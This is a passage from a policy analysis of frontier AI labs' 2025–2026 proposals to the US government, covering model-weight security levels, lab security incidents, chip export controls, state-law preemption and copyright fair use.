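| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors | Large losses of productivity and convenience |
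| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, protection equivalent to top secret, eight independent layers of security | Security comes before keeping the service running |

The gap between SL4 and SL5 is large. SL4 covers the kind of operation that each of the top countries can carry out more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers the handful that a government cares about most. Thiergart and colleagues compare an SL5 operation to 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. If Anthropic was right about the value of frontier models, stealing them could well become one of a government's top priorities.

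RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, the highest of its five security levels, was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. This supports the labs' claim that they cannot fully protect their models alone. But a company can take most of the measures in SL1 to SL3 without the government.

RAND's experts agreed much less about the upper security levels than the lower ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some said model weights could not be secure unless a lab brought the number of people with access down to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed most about measures that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

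The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives concrete examples of these burdens. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, whose contributors include security engineers from frontier labs. The draft's acknowledgments include Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, though this does not mean they endorse it. Under the draft, a lab would develop its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The model weights would stay in enclaves, each inside a single building and built to standards adapted from those for facilities that handle top-secret intelligence. Staff would go through five tiers of vetting and monitoring, and no one could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

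Two of the consequences would restrict how labs train and deploy models. Any data transfer too large for an enclave's deliberately narrow connection would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Anthropic had told OSTP that training a frontier model would soon require "networked computing clusters." If those clusters were in different places, SL5 could rule out the way Anthropic expected to train. The other consequence is that a model on a network with no outside connections cannot answer questions from the public, so SL5, as drafted, suits a model that a lab keeps for its own research. RAND had also found that labs would need new technology before they could meet SL5 while serving customers online.

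Methods are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who consulted 20 experts, identified 44 ways in which methods can leak. Spying through people was among the most feasible for attackers at every level, and employees can accidentally give away a valuable idea at a party or in a conference talk. Protecting methods at the top two levels could require labs to divide research into compartments and restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Researchers would then learn less from one another, and outsiders would have less chance to find mistakes in a lab's work. A lab could impose all of these restrictions without a government order.

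### What the government delivered

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 accepted the labs' basic request. It recommended that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect AI from hackers and insiders, but set no budget or deadline. The plan also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, but listed them under military and intelligence use. Commercial labs could adopt the same standards, and may have to if they want classified work.

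The plan's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's intelligence channels was a new AI information-sharing center at the Department of Homeland Security. Cybersecurity Dive described its purpose as sharing AI threat information across critical infrastructure. That would help a power company whose AI tools are under attack. It is less clear that it would do much for a lab protecting its model weights, especially since the labs were not a separate critical infrastructure sector when IAPS asked for that designation.

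Congress went further in December 2025 in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense law. Its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. The agency must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and the parts of AI development that would help an adversary most. This resembles the DOE/DNI study that Anthropic had proposed, but a different agency is in charge and the section doesn't mention controlling agentic models. The NSA can consult private companies only if they are willing, and labs have no duty to follow the guidance. The NSA may also issue the guidance in classified form, in which case a lab would need cleared staff to read it.

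The only binding measure, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Defense Department to create a security framework for the AI it buys. According to *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell, the framework covers model weights, source code and the methods used to develop a model, with the strictest requirements for highly capable systems. Lawfare reports that the standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. Anthropic had asked for incentives of roughly this kind. Labs that sell to the military will have to pay for the extra security first and then try to recover the money through their prices. The framework does not apply to labs that do no defense work, even if their models are equally worth stealing.

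The technology for SL5 was still incomplete in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues found that some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on a separate processor, and that makers of commercial chips did not try to defend against physical attacks. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed hardware protection for weights as something researchers needed to develop.

### How secure are the labs in late 2026?

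Labs do not publish their security levels, so outsiders rely on estimates and incidents. In *Security*, an undated talk, the leader of the SL5 Task Force, who works with the labs' security teams, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that is still roughly correct, most labs could stop common criminals but not a determined state.

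Two incidents in October 2026 are consistent with that estimate, although neither involved weights. The first began on September 30, when a recording device turned up in an executive meeting room at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026) reported that it was plugged into the back of a television, and Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* reported that it was wrapped in toilet paper. OpenAI went to the FBI and fired an engineer, whom agents arrested on October 9. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that officials alleged an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology.

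*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) identified the engineer as a Saudi national who had joined OpenAI in 2025. The engineer's nationality is not evidence that a government was involved. If the charge is true, an insider used equipment that almost anyone could buy to seek the kind of knowledge that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider hardest to protect. Encrypting the weights would not have helped, but better vetting might have.

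In the other incident, Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents entered through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists what they could see, including meeting notes, pay and job-offer details, and internal Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, it closed off the access the same day, and the agents did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug-bounty rules, which Cathedral disputed.

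If Anthropic's account is accurate, the separation between its office systems and its models worked. This matters because an attacker who gets into a company's email should not be able to reach its weights. But RAND places reviews of suppliers' security at SL2, and a startup's agents found a way in through a supplier in half a day. The data could also be useful to a spy, since meeting notes may describe research methods and salary records would help someone decide which employee to try to bribe.

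Classified intelligence, which all three labs might have received under their proposals, would probably not have prevented either incident. A lab does not need the government's help to search its meeting rooms or check its software suppliers. Government help matters more for SL4 and SL5, but labs may not reach SL5 in time. Anthropic expected powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and expects a lab to then need up to six months to switch it on. If both timetables are right, labs will have the models Anthropic warned about for at least several months, and possibly more than two years, before they can protect them from the most capable states.

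## Why do the labs disagree about export controls?

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in March 2025 that China should not get the most advanced American chips, and Google supported the security goals behind the controls. They disagreed about sales to the rest of the world, and nearly all of their arguments concerned the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Anthropic wanted tighter limits because it feared that chips sold to other countries would end up in China. OpenAI wanted looser limits for most of those countries because it feared they would turn to Chinese technology if they couldn't get enough from America. Google objected mainly to the cost for American cloud companies.

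### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

Earlier controls covered China and a limited group of other countries. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The rule made exceptions that depended mostly on where the buyer and its parent company were based.

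| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No license and no national limit, if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates | Limited quantities, by three routes |
| Bottom | China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under a US arms embargo | License required, and BIS would normally refuse it |

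BIS counted chips in units of total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI when the labs wrote to OSTP, has a TPP of about 15,800.

Buyers in the middle tier could get chips in three ways. A small buyer needed no license for up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. A larger buyer could apply for a license, which BIS would normally grant until the country had used up its allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates that to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 100,000 if the country's government gave the United States security assurances. Third, data center operators that passed a security review could each install the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in a country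 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027, without using any of the country's allocation.

BIS set the operators' limits to stay about a year behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. Middle-tier countries could therefore run AI services and train decent models, but the largest clusters would stay in the United States and its closest allies.

American cloud companies faced different limits. Once approved, they could build data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could place no more than 25 percent of it in countries outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries. A company with a million H100s, for example, could have put at most 70,000 of them in India.

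### What the labs wanted to change

Anthropic wanted to strengthen the rule and extend it to the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. The rule didn't cover the H20 because BIS defined advanced chips only by their processing performance, and the H20 has too little to qualify, though it has a lot of memory. Anthropic conceded that the H20 is worse than the H100 for initial training. But the H20 is very good at generating text, which had become an important part of training too. In reinforcement learning, a model generates an enormous amount of text as it attempts many problems, and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed.

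Anthropic's second request was that countries with a high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. The Diffusion Rule gave a bigger allocation to governments that made such promises, but Anthropic wanted to make the promises a condition of hosting large data centers at all.

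It also asked the administration to consider lowering the 1,700-chip threshold. It did not propose a new one, but suggested that the officials who already review export licenses work it out.

OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but sort countries differently. Lehane proposed reserving the middle tier for countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach China and its allies. Countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed a low risk of diversion could join the top tier. Middle-tier countries would get help to move up.

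The reasoning was openly commercial. Lehane asked the government to treat the whole world apart from China and its few allies as the total addressable market, and to win over as much of it as possible. He also wanted to "eliminate country caps on compute." Top-tier countries had no national caps under the Diffusion Rule, so the change would mostly have helped countries about to join the top tier.

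OpenAI did want safeguards. Besides securing model weights, data centers in top-tier countries might have to avoid Chinese equipment, refuse work for the Chinese military and remain under the control of companies from top-tier countries. The proposal's political test was weak. A country would pass by using AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens," which is easy to promise and hard to measure. Two months later, OpenAI announced a huge data center project in the United Arab Emirates, a middle-tier country and an absolute monarchy. Either OpenAI thought the Emirates could pass the test, or it didn't consider the test very important.

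The market-share argument is also stronger for models than for chips. A country that cannot get an American model can download a Chinese one for free. But China was short of advanced chips in 2025, so a country that had used up its allocation of Nvidia chips could not easily have bought 50,000 equivalent chips from Huawei. BIS had also placed no new restrictions on using American models over the internet, so companies in middle-tier countries could still have built their products on ChatGPT or Claude running on chips in the United States.

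Google was the least specific. It warned that the rule might undermine the administration's economic goals, and it complained of "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. It probably meant the 25 and 7 percent limits, since these would have restricted where its cloud business could grow. It wanted faster licensing and controls aimed at "the most pertinent risks." Google and Anthropic did agree that BIS needed more resources to enforce the rules, and Google suggested that the bureau use AI to monitor supply chains and catch smugglers.

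### How ten buyers could have avoided a license

If ten companies in a middle-tier country each ordered 1,699 H100s, they would get 16,990 chips in total without any of them needing a license. Anthropic put the price of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, so the ten orders would cost about $400 million.

BIS set the limit per buyer and per calendar year, and counted purchases from all sellers together. A buyer that had already received 1,699 H100s would need a license for any significant number more until January. Anthropic described the limit as applying to orders, which might suggest that one company could place ten of them, but a smuggler would need ten companies to place ten orders at the limit without a license.

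Anthropic was right that these purchases did not count toward the country's allocation, so the country could still import its full 790 million TPP under license. The ten companies' chips come to about 269 million TPP, or 34 percent of that allocation. If the companies bought the same number in each of 2025, 2026 and 2027, they would have 50,970 chips, slightly more than the entire allocation would allow.

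Anthropic's phrase "without review" is a little too strong. The seller had to ship to the buyer itself, not through a distributor. It also had to get a certificate that the purchase stayed within the limit and send it to BIS within 30 days of the export. Shipments above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) required the seller to notify BIS. Companies with a Chinese parent could not use the exemption. BIS would therefore have known about the ten buyers, but a false certificate could have reached it a month after the chips left.

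| | What would happen to the ten orders |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | No license needed, and none of the 16,990 chips count toward the allocation |
| Anthropic | Each order above the new, lower threshold needs a license and counts toward the allocation |
| Lehane, for OpenAI | No cap if the country joins the top tier; stricter security conditions if it has a record of diversion |
| Google | No specific change, but a better-equipped BIS could check more buyers |

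Anthropic's 50,000-chip agreement would not have affected these orders in the first year, because they totaled only 16,990 chips. Lowering the license threshold would have worked better. At 500 chips, for instance, the ten companies could have bought only 5,000 a year without a license. But ordinary buyers, such as a university or a hospital chain that wanted 1,000 chips, would have had to wait for approval. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off but did not estimate how many chips smugglers had obtained through small orders. It could not have had much evidence about this particular exemption, since companies did not have to comply with the rule until May 2025.

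### Controls on model weights

The Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of some model weights, which are much easier to move than chips. BIS required a license to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level it expected the next generation of models to reach. It would normally refuse licenses for destinations outside the top tier. BIS reasoned that a thief or smuggler needs to succeed only once, since anyone can copy the weights afterward.

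The rule had generous exceptions. An American lab could store its own weights at a data center in a middle-tier country if it met certain security standards. Open models were exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have reason to divert them. A developer that released a very strong open model would therefore have loosened the controls on its competitors' closed models.

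BIS said it exempted open models mainly because they were less capable than the best closed ones and because their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks "for now." Both were judgments about conditions in January 2025, and BIS said it would keep watching. Export controls on open models would also be difficult in practice, because anyone in China can download weights once they are on the internet. Requiring a license to export them would therefore amount to restricting their publication.

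Anthropic asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" without saying which models it meant or whether they included open ones. OpenAI's Lehane wrote that controls on weights, "if any," should leave room for sales abroad. OpenAI, then, saw an American model running abroad as partly a success, while Anthropic saw it mostly as a theft risk.

Meta opposed export controls on open models because it thought the controls would help DeepSeek. The AI Alliance (2025), a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that Meta and IBM launched in 2023, also opposed them. It argued in its comment that they would hurt American companies without stopping adversaries from developing their own AI. It added that promoting open models would let the administration set international standards for how AI systems work together and stay secure, and would let partners abroad build on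 American work. The Alliance said the comment did not represent the views of any particular member.

DeepSeek's R1 supports part of this argument, because it showed that a Chinese company could build a good model and give it away. But China could still gain from a better American model. The Alliance also claimed that open American models are valuable enough for the world to depend on, and that adversaries would gain little from them. Both claims can be true only if adversaries already have models about as good. That was a reasonable description of many open models in 2025, but it would not justify publishing a model far ahead of anything in China, especially one that could help make weapons.

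The Alliance's argument about competition was better. Free models push down the prices of closed ones and let small companies build products without paying to train a model. Both effects benefit the economy rather than national security, and OpenAI and Anthropic would bear part of the cost.

### From the Diffusion Rule to rented chips

The Diffusion Rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule.

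Nvidia had been among the loudest opponents. It argued that the rule would drive foreign customers to competitors without making the United States safer. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, also said that the controls on China had failed because they took away much of Nvidia's Chinese market and encouraged China to make its own chips. This extends OpenAI's market-share argument to China itself. OpenAI doesn't go that far because Chinese AI developers are its competitors, whereas for Nvidia they are potential customers.

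In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 chip to China, a restriction Anthropic wanted. The administration reversed itself in July, which Anthropic opposed, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. The revenue share is difficult to explain on security grounds, because it does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military.

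The administration then approved the H200, which has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) summarizes the January 2026 rule, under which BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell chips like the H200 to China and began to judge each application on its merits. Exporters had to show that there was enough supply for American customers and have the chips tested in the United States. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists further conditions, including a ban on military uses and a cap on the total computing power exported, set at half of what American customers had bought for use at home.

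That limit was generous compared with the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule. If American customers bought 200,000 H200s, China could get up to 100,000, about twice the standard three-year allocation the rule gave a middle-tier country such as Poland. Anthropic clearly opposed selling such chips to China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which is an exaggeration, since nearly all uses of an H200 are harmless.

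The end of the Diffusion Rule also created confusion about Chinese companies abroad. Quartz (2026) described a dispute over whether they had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the necessary licenses. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never applied to these sales, because they already required a license before the rule. The dispute supports Anthropic's broader concern about third countries, although subsidiaries are a different loophole from the small orders that concern Anthropic.

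Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, caused a separate dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic cited this as another reason for chip controls, since a company needs chips to train on the answers it collects. It could also be evidence that the controls are less effective than they seem, because a company can save computing power by copying. Both effects are probably real, and Anthropic's numbers don't show which is larger.

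By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their limits on using their models' outputs to train other models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026). These are company rules, not export controls, and they can also protect the labs from American competitors, so national security is unlikely to be the only motive.

The administration's replacement for the Diffusion Rule arrived that same month and dealt mainly with rented chips. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been able to rent them over the internet from data centers in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that this was legal because BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely is not an export. The Diffusion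 Rule had only partly restricted the practice, by requiring top-tier buyers that used its license exception to promise not to rent enough computing power to companies from other tiers for them to train a controlled model.

The new rule took effect on November 19 and set a much lower limit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another embargoed country. Data centers that are linked to share work count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

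BIS also introduced license requirements for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it saw a risk of diversion. American companies operating in those countries are exempt, though the exporter must report the sales. BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which is unusual for an export control. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) noted that the rule came during upheaval at Nvidia, where Huang had just stepped down. Nvidia's troubles probably made it harder for the company to fight the rule, though the timing does not show that they caused it.

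Each lab got part of what it had requested in March 2025. If the ten buyers in the example were Malaysian companies, they would now apparently need licenses for all 16,990 chips, which is stricter than anything Anthropic had specified. But Anthropic had not asked OSTP to restrict rented chips, and the controls on model weights that it did request are gone. OpenAI got an end to the national caps and kept the exception for chip manufacturing that Lehane had asked the government to maintain. Google no longer faces the 7 percent limit, and the exemption for American companies gives it an advantage over local cloud providers in the five countries. But cloud companies must now find out who owns their large customers.

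### How far do the positions follow the money?

In 2025 all of these positions fit the companies' business interests. Google rents out computing power around the world and objected to limits on that business. Meta gave its models away and defended open models. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips. OpenAI needed foreign customers and partners for its data centers and asked for a rule that would let more countries have them.

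Anthropic's interest is less direct. It sells access to closed models and does not sell chips, so tighter controls would cost it little revenue. They would slow Chinese competitors and could leave more chips for American buyers. Controls on weights would barely affect Anthropic because it does not publish its own. A skeptic could reasonably say that Anthropic was asking the government to hold back its rivals.

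Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence against that charge. The Diffusion Rule restricted cloud businesses like those of Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest investors, yet Anthropic wanted to tighten it. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, which an executive said cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Amodei still made the North Korea comparison two months later. A company that only wanted to please its investors would not have done this. Anthropic could still have been acting in its long-term interests, because holding back DeepSeek for several years might be worth more than the lost sales. Since both conviction and self-interest could lead Anthropic to support chip controls, its conduct shows that it is committed to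 them but not exactly why.

OpenAI's conduct suggests the opposite. In October 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report in which congressional aides and lobbyists said that OpenAI had stopped pushing for controls on chip sales to China. OpenAI had an obvious reason to avoid a fight with Nvidia, which had announced a plan in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in it. The evidence is limited, since lobbyists have their own interests and a company may go quiet because it has more urgent issues. But Lehane had told OSTP that China should be "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems." If the report is right, OpenAI stopped pressing the part of its 2025 position that conflicted most directly with Nvidia's business.

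## How do the labs use national security to argue against state laws and copyright limits?

OpenAI told OSTP that state AI laws and strict copyright rules would help China. Google also wanted relief from both, mostly for economic reasons, while Anthropic did not ask for relief from either. Because overriding state laws takes an act of Congress and the courts decide what counts as fair use, the labs and their backers also made the argument to Congress and state governments and, by 2026, in elections.

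### What would OpenAI have given up?

Lehane made preemption the first of OpenAI's proposals. It would be part of the voluntary partnership, in which companies would provide information and access in exchange for relief from state rules and other benefits. The Commerce Department would run the program, companies of any size could join, and agencies would get secure federal facilities for testing models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills already introduced by state legislators in 2025.

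This bargain would commit the government more firmly than the companies. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis," so they could presumably decide how much to share and when to stop. The relief would come from an act of Congress, which would bind every state until Congress repealed it. Lehane did not say whether state laws would apply again to a lab that let the government test one model and then withheld the next. He did limit the liability protections to "participating" companies, so Congress could have written the law to end a lab's protection when it stopped cooperating. Without such a clause, the government would grant the relief with no assurance that labs would keep cooperating.

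The figure of 781 also overstates the problem. It counts bills, most of which never become law, and it covers AI in general, while Lehane requested relief only from state rules on "frontier model security." His only example was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier. Still, the legislature had passed SB 1047, so OpenAI had some reason to worry about similar bills.

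OpenAI already held this position before Trump returned to office. In August 2024, it opposed SB 1047 in a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of AI's importance to national security and competitiveness.

### Do state laws help Chinese developers?

Lehane argued that state laws are "easier to enforce" against American companies than Chinese ones. This difference would help China significantly only if the laws noticeably slowed American labs but not their Chinese competitors.

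The paperwork required by California's SB 53 is a small burden for a frontier lab. The law, the successor to SB 1047, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* cites an official estimate of 333 hours of work for a similar federal reporting rule that BIS had proposed. AEI also asked three language models, whose first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

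At $300 an hour, 1,140 hours would cost $342,000, less than 0.2 percent of the nearly $200 million that Google reportedly spent to train Gemini Ultra. Asking chatbots is not a reliable way to estimate costs, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would hardly decide a race with China. The fines are also modest for companies of this size. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows $3 million for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

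Complying with fifty state laws would cost more than complying with one, but not fifty times more if the laws are similar. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. A lab can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, though it would also have to check whether the two states define an incident the same way.

A state law that delayed releases could reduce the American lead more than one that only required paperwork. If a state made labs wait three months for an audit before each release, and Chinese developers were six months behind, the wait would halve the American lead in products on the market, though labs could still train their next models in the meantime. OpenAI's argument is more persuasive against laws that states might pass than against California's SB 53, which does not require such a wait.

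SB 53 does not exempt Chinese companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a sufficiently large model. The threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold, so the law would not have covered V3 or an American model of the same size. A company like Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue limit, so the heaviest duties would apply to it once it trained a large enough model.

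Enforcement is a bigger problem, and Lehane was right that there is a gap. California can fine a company that has offices or customers there, but it has little power over a developer in Hangzhou that puts its weights online. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered auditors and providers of computing power. An American cloud company could therefore sell access to a Chinese model in Los Angeles even if the developer ignored SB 53.

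But preemption would not close that gap, because a federal safety law would be just as hard to enforce in Hangzhou unless Congress also made American cloud companies responsible for the foreign models they host. Lehane's argument counts against regulating American labs at any level of government, though he did not go that far. A better argument for federal rules is that the federal government, unlike California, has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

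### Google's version

Google also wanted preemption, which it called "properly a federal prerogative," but unlike OpenAI, it did not propose preemption as a reward for joining a government program. Axios (2025) reported that IBM also wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, and that TechNet, a technology lobbying group, wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until there were national standards.

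Google also opposed broad disclosure requirements that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy products, or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards. Only the last is clearly a security concern, and a law could address it by letting companies redact sensitive details. Google preferred that companies publish model cards and technical reports, which describe a model and its tests. Most large developers already produced these. Google also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models, which would be a large exemption if it covered biological attacks.

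Google proposed "home government" testing, under the slogan "test once, run everywhere." An American lab would work with the US government on narrow tests of whether its model could, for example, help with a cyberattack, and countries with a reciprocal agreement would accept the results.

The idea has advantages. Few governments can test whether a model can explain how to build a nuclear weapon, and those that can are unlikely to share the classified material behind their tests. Repeating the same test in twenty countries would also waste time. But a government that wants its companies to dominate the world market has a reason to be lenient with them. France or India would have to trust an American result that it could not check. And if every country accepted tests from a developer's home government, China could certify DeepSeek's models for sale in the United States. Google avoided this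 problem by proposing to work with "aligned countries."

American states could also use Google's idea. California and New York could each accept a report written for the other, which would remove much of the duplication without a federal law overriding state laws.

### Did Anthropic ask for preemption?

Anthropic did not ask for preemption in its ten-page submission, and it mentioned state governments only in connection with permits for power plants and data centers. In the conclusion, it asked the administration to encourage labs to share more about how they develop, test and protect their models, and to move toward "a common standard of information disclosure." This was almost the opposite of Google's request, though Anthropic did not propose a legal duty to disclose.

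Anthropic said nothing about state laws in March 2025, but in July it wrote that it shared the administration's concern about a "burdensome patchwork of laws" and that transparency requirements should ideally come from a single national standard. It still opposed stopping states from acting "if the federal government fails to act." OpenAI wanted relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation, while Anthropic wanted binding federal rules in place before states were blocked from regulating.

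Anthropic's submission doesn't mention copyright either, although the company had as much to lose as OpenAI and authors were suing it at the time for training Claude on their books. Anthropic may have decided that the White House could not help with a lawsuit, or been content to let other companies make the argument.

### Is the race over without fair use?

Fair use is an exception in American copyright law that lets people use protected works without permission in some circumstances. Lehane called applying it to AI training "a matter of national security" and wrote that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over." That conclusion depends on three factual claims:

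1. Chinese developers will train on copyrighted works whatever American law allows.
2. Without fair use, American labs will not be able to use those works.
3. The difference in data will be large enough to decide the race.

The first claim is plausible, though Lehane offered no evidence beyond China's support for its industries. The second is too strong, because labs can buy licenses, and OpenAI had already signed deals with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp. Google told OSTP that copyright exceptions spare companies "unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with data holders. That is a complaint about the price and trouble of licensing, not a claim that it is impossible. Some owners would refuse to sell, and the owners of many books are hard to find, so labs would lose some data and pay for the rest.

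Lehane offered no support for the third claim. Data matters, but so do chips, electricity and training methods, and the rest of his letter treated several of these as decisive too. DeepSeek's success owed a lot to better training methods. An American lab with ten times the computing power and somewhat less training data could well stay ahead.

Even if all three claims were true, they would not make AI training fair use. Copyright law requires judges to consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it someone copied, and the effect on the market for it. Judges may weigh other things, including the public benefit, but the law doesn't list competition with China as a factor. A security need for data would be a better reason for Congress to let labs use the works and pay a set fee. Under a similar federal law, the government and contractors acting for it can already use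 a copyrighted work, and the owner's remedy is to claim compensation. Lehane's stronger legal argument, which didn't involve China, was that OpenAI's models learn patterns from works and don't replace them in the market.

Rights holders responded to the same consultation, including the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, according to Just Security. In March 2025, more than 400 actors, musicians and filmmakers also wrote to OSTP to oppose the requests by OpenAI and Google. They argued that AI companies could negotiate licenses like everyone else, and that America's film, music and publishing industries are also a source of national strength. Licensing is a good answer to the claim that labs would have no data. It is a weaker answer for small startups that cannot afford licenses, a group that did not include OpenAI.

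The administration left copyright out of the AI Action Plan, but Trump made much the same argument as Lehane when he presented the plan. He said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book they learn from, and that China was not paying.

Trial judges have been less interested in China. Their main rulings in 2025 were mixed:

- In February, a month before OpenAI's letter, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defense by Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Ross's product was not a generative model.
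- In June, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.
- Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against a group of authors. He stressed that they had argued their case badly, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

Chhabria also rejected the idea that losing such cases would stop AI development. He reasoned that companies expecting to earn billions or trillions of dollars would find a way to pay authors if they needed the books that badly. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. It had raised $13 billion from investors that same month.

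These rulings do not bind other courts, but they show that a lab can win on fair use without the security argument and can keep competing after losing a large copyright case.

### From the moratorium to the RAISE Act

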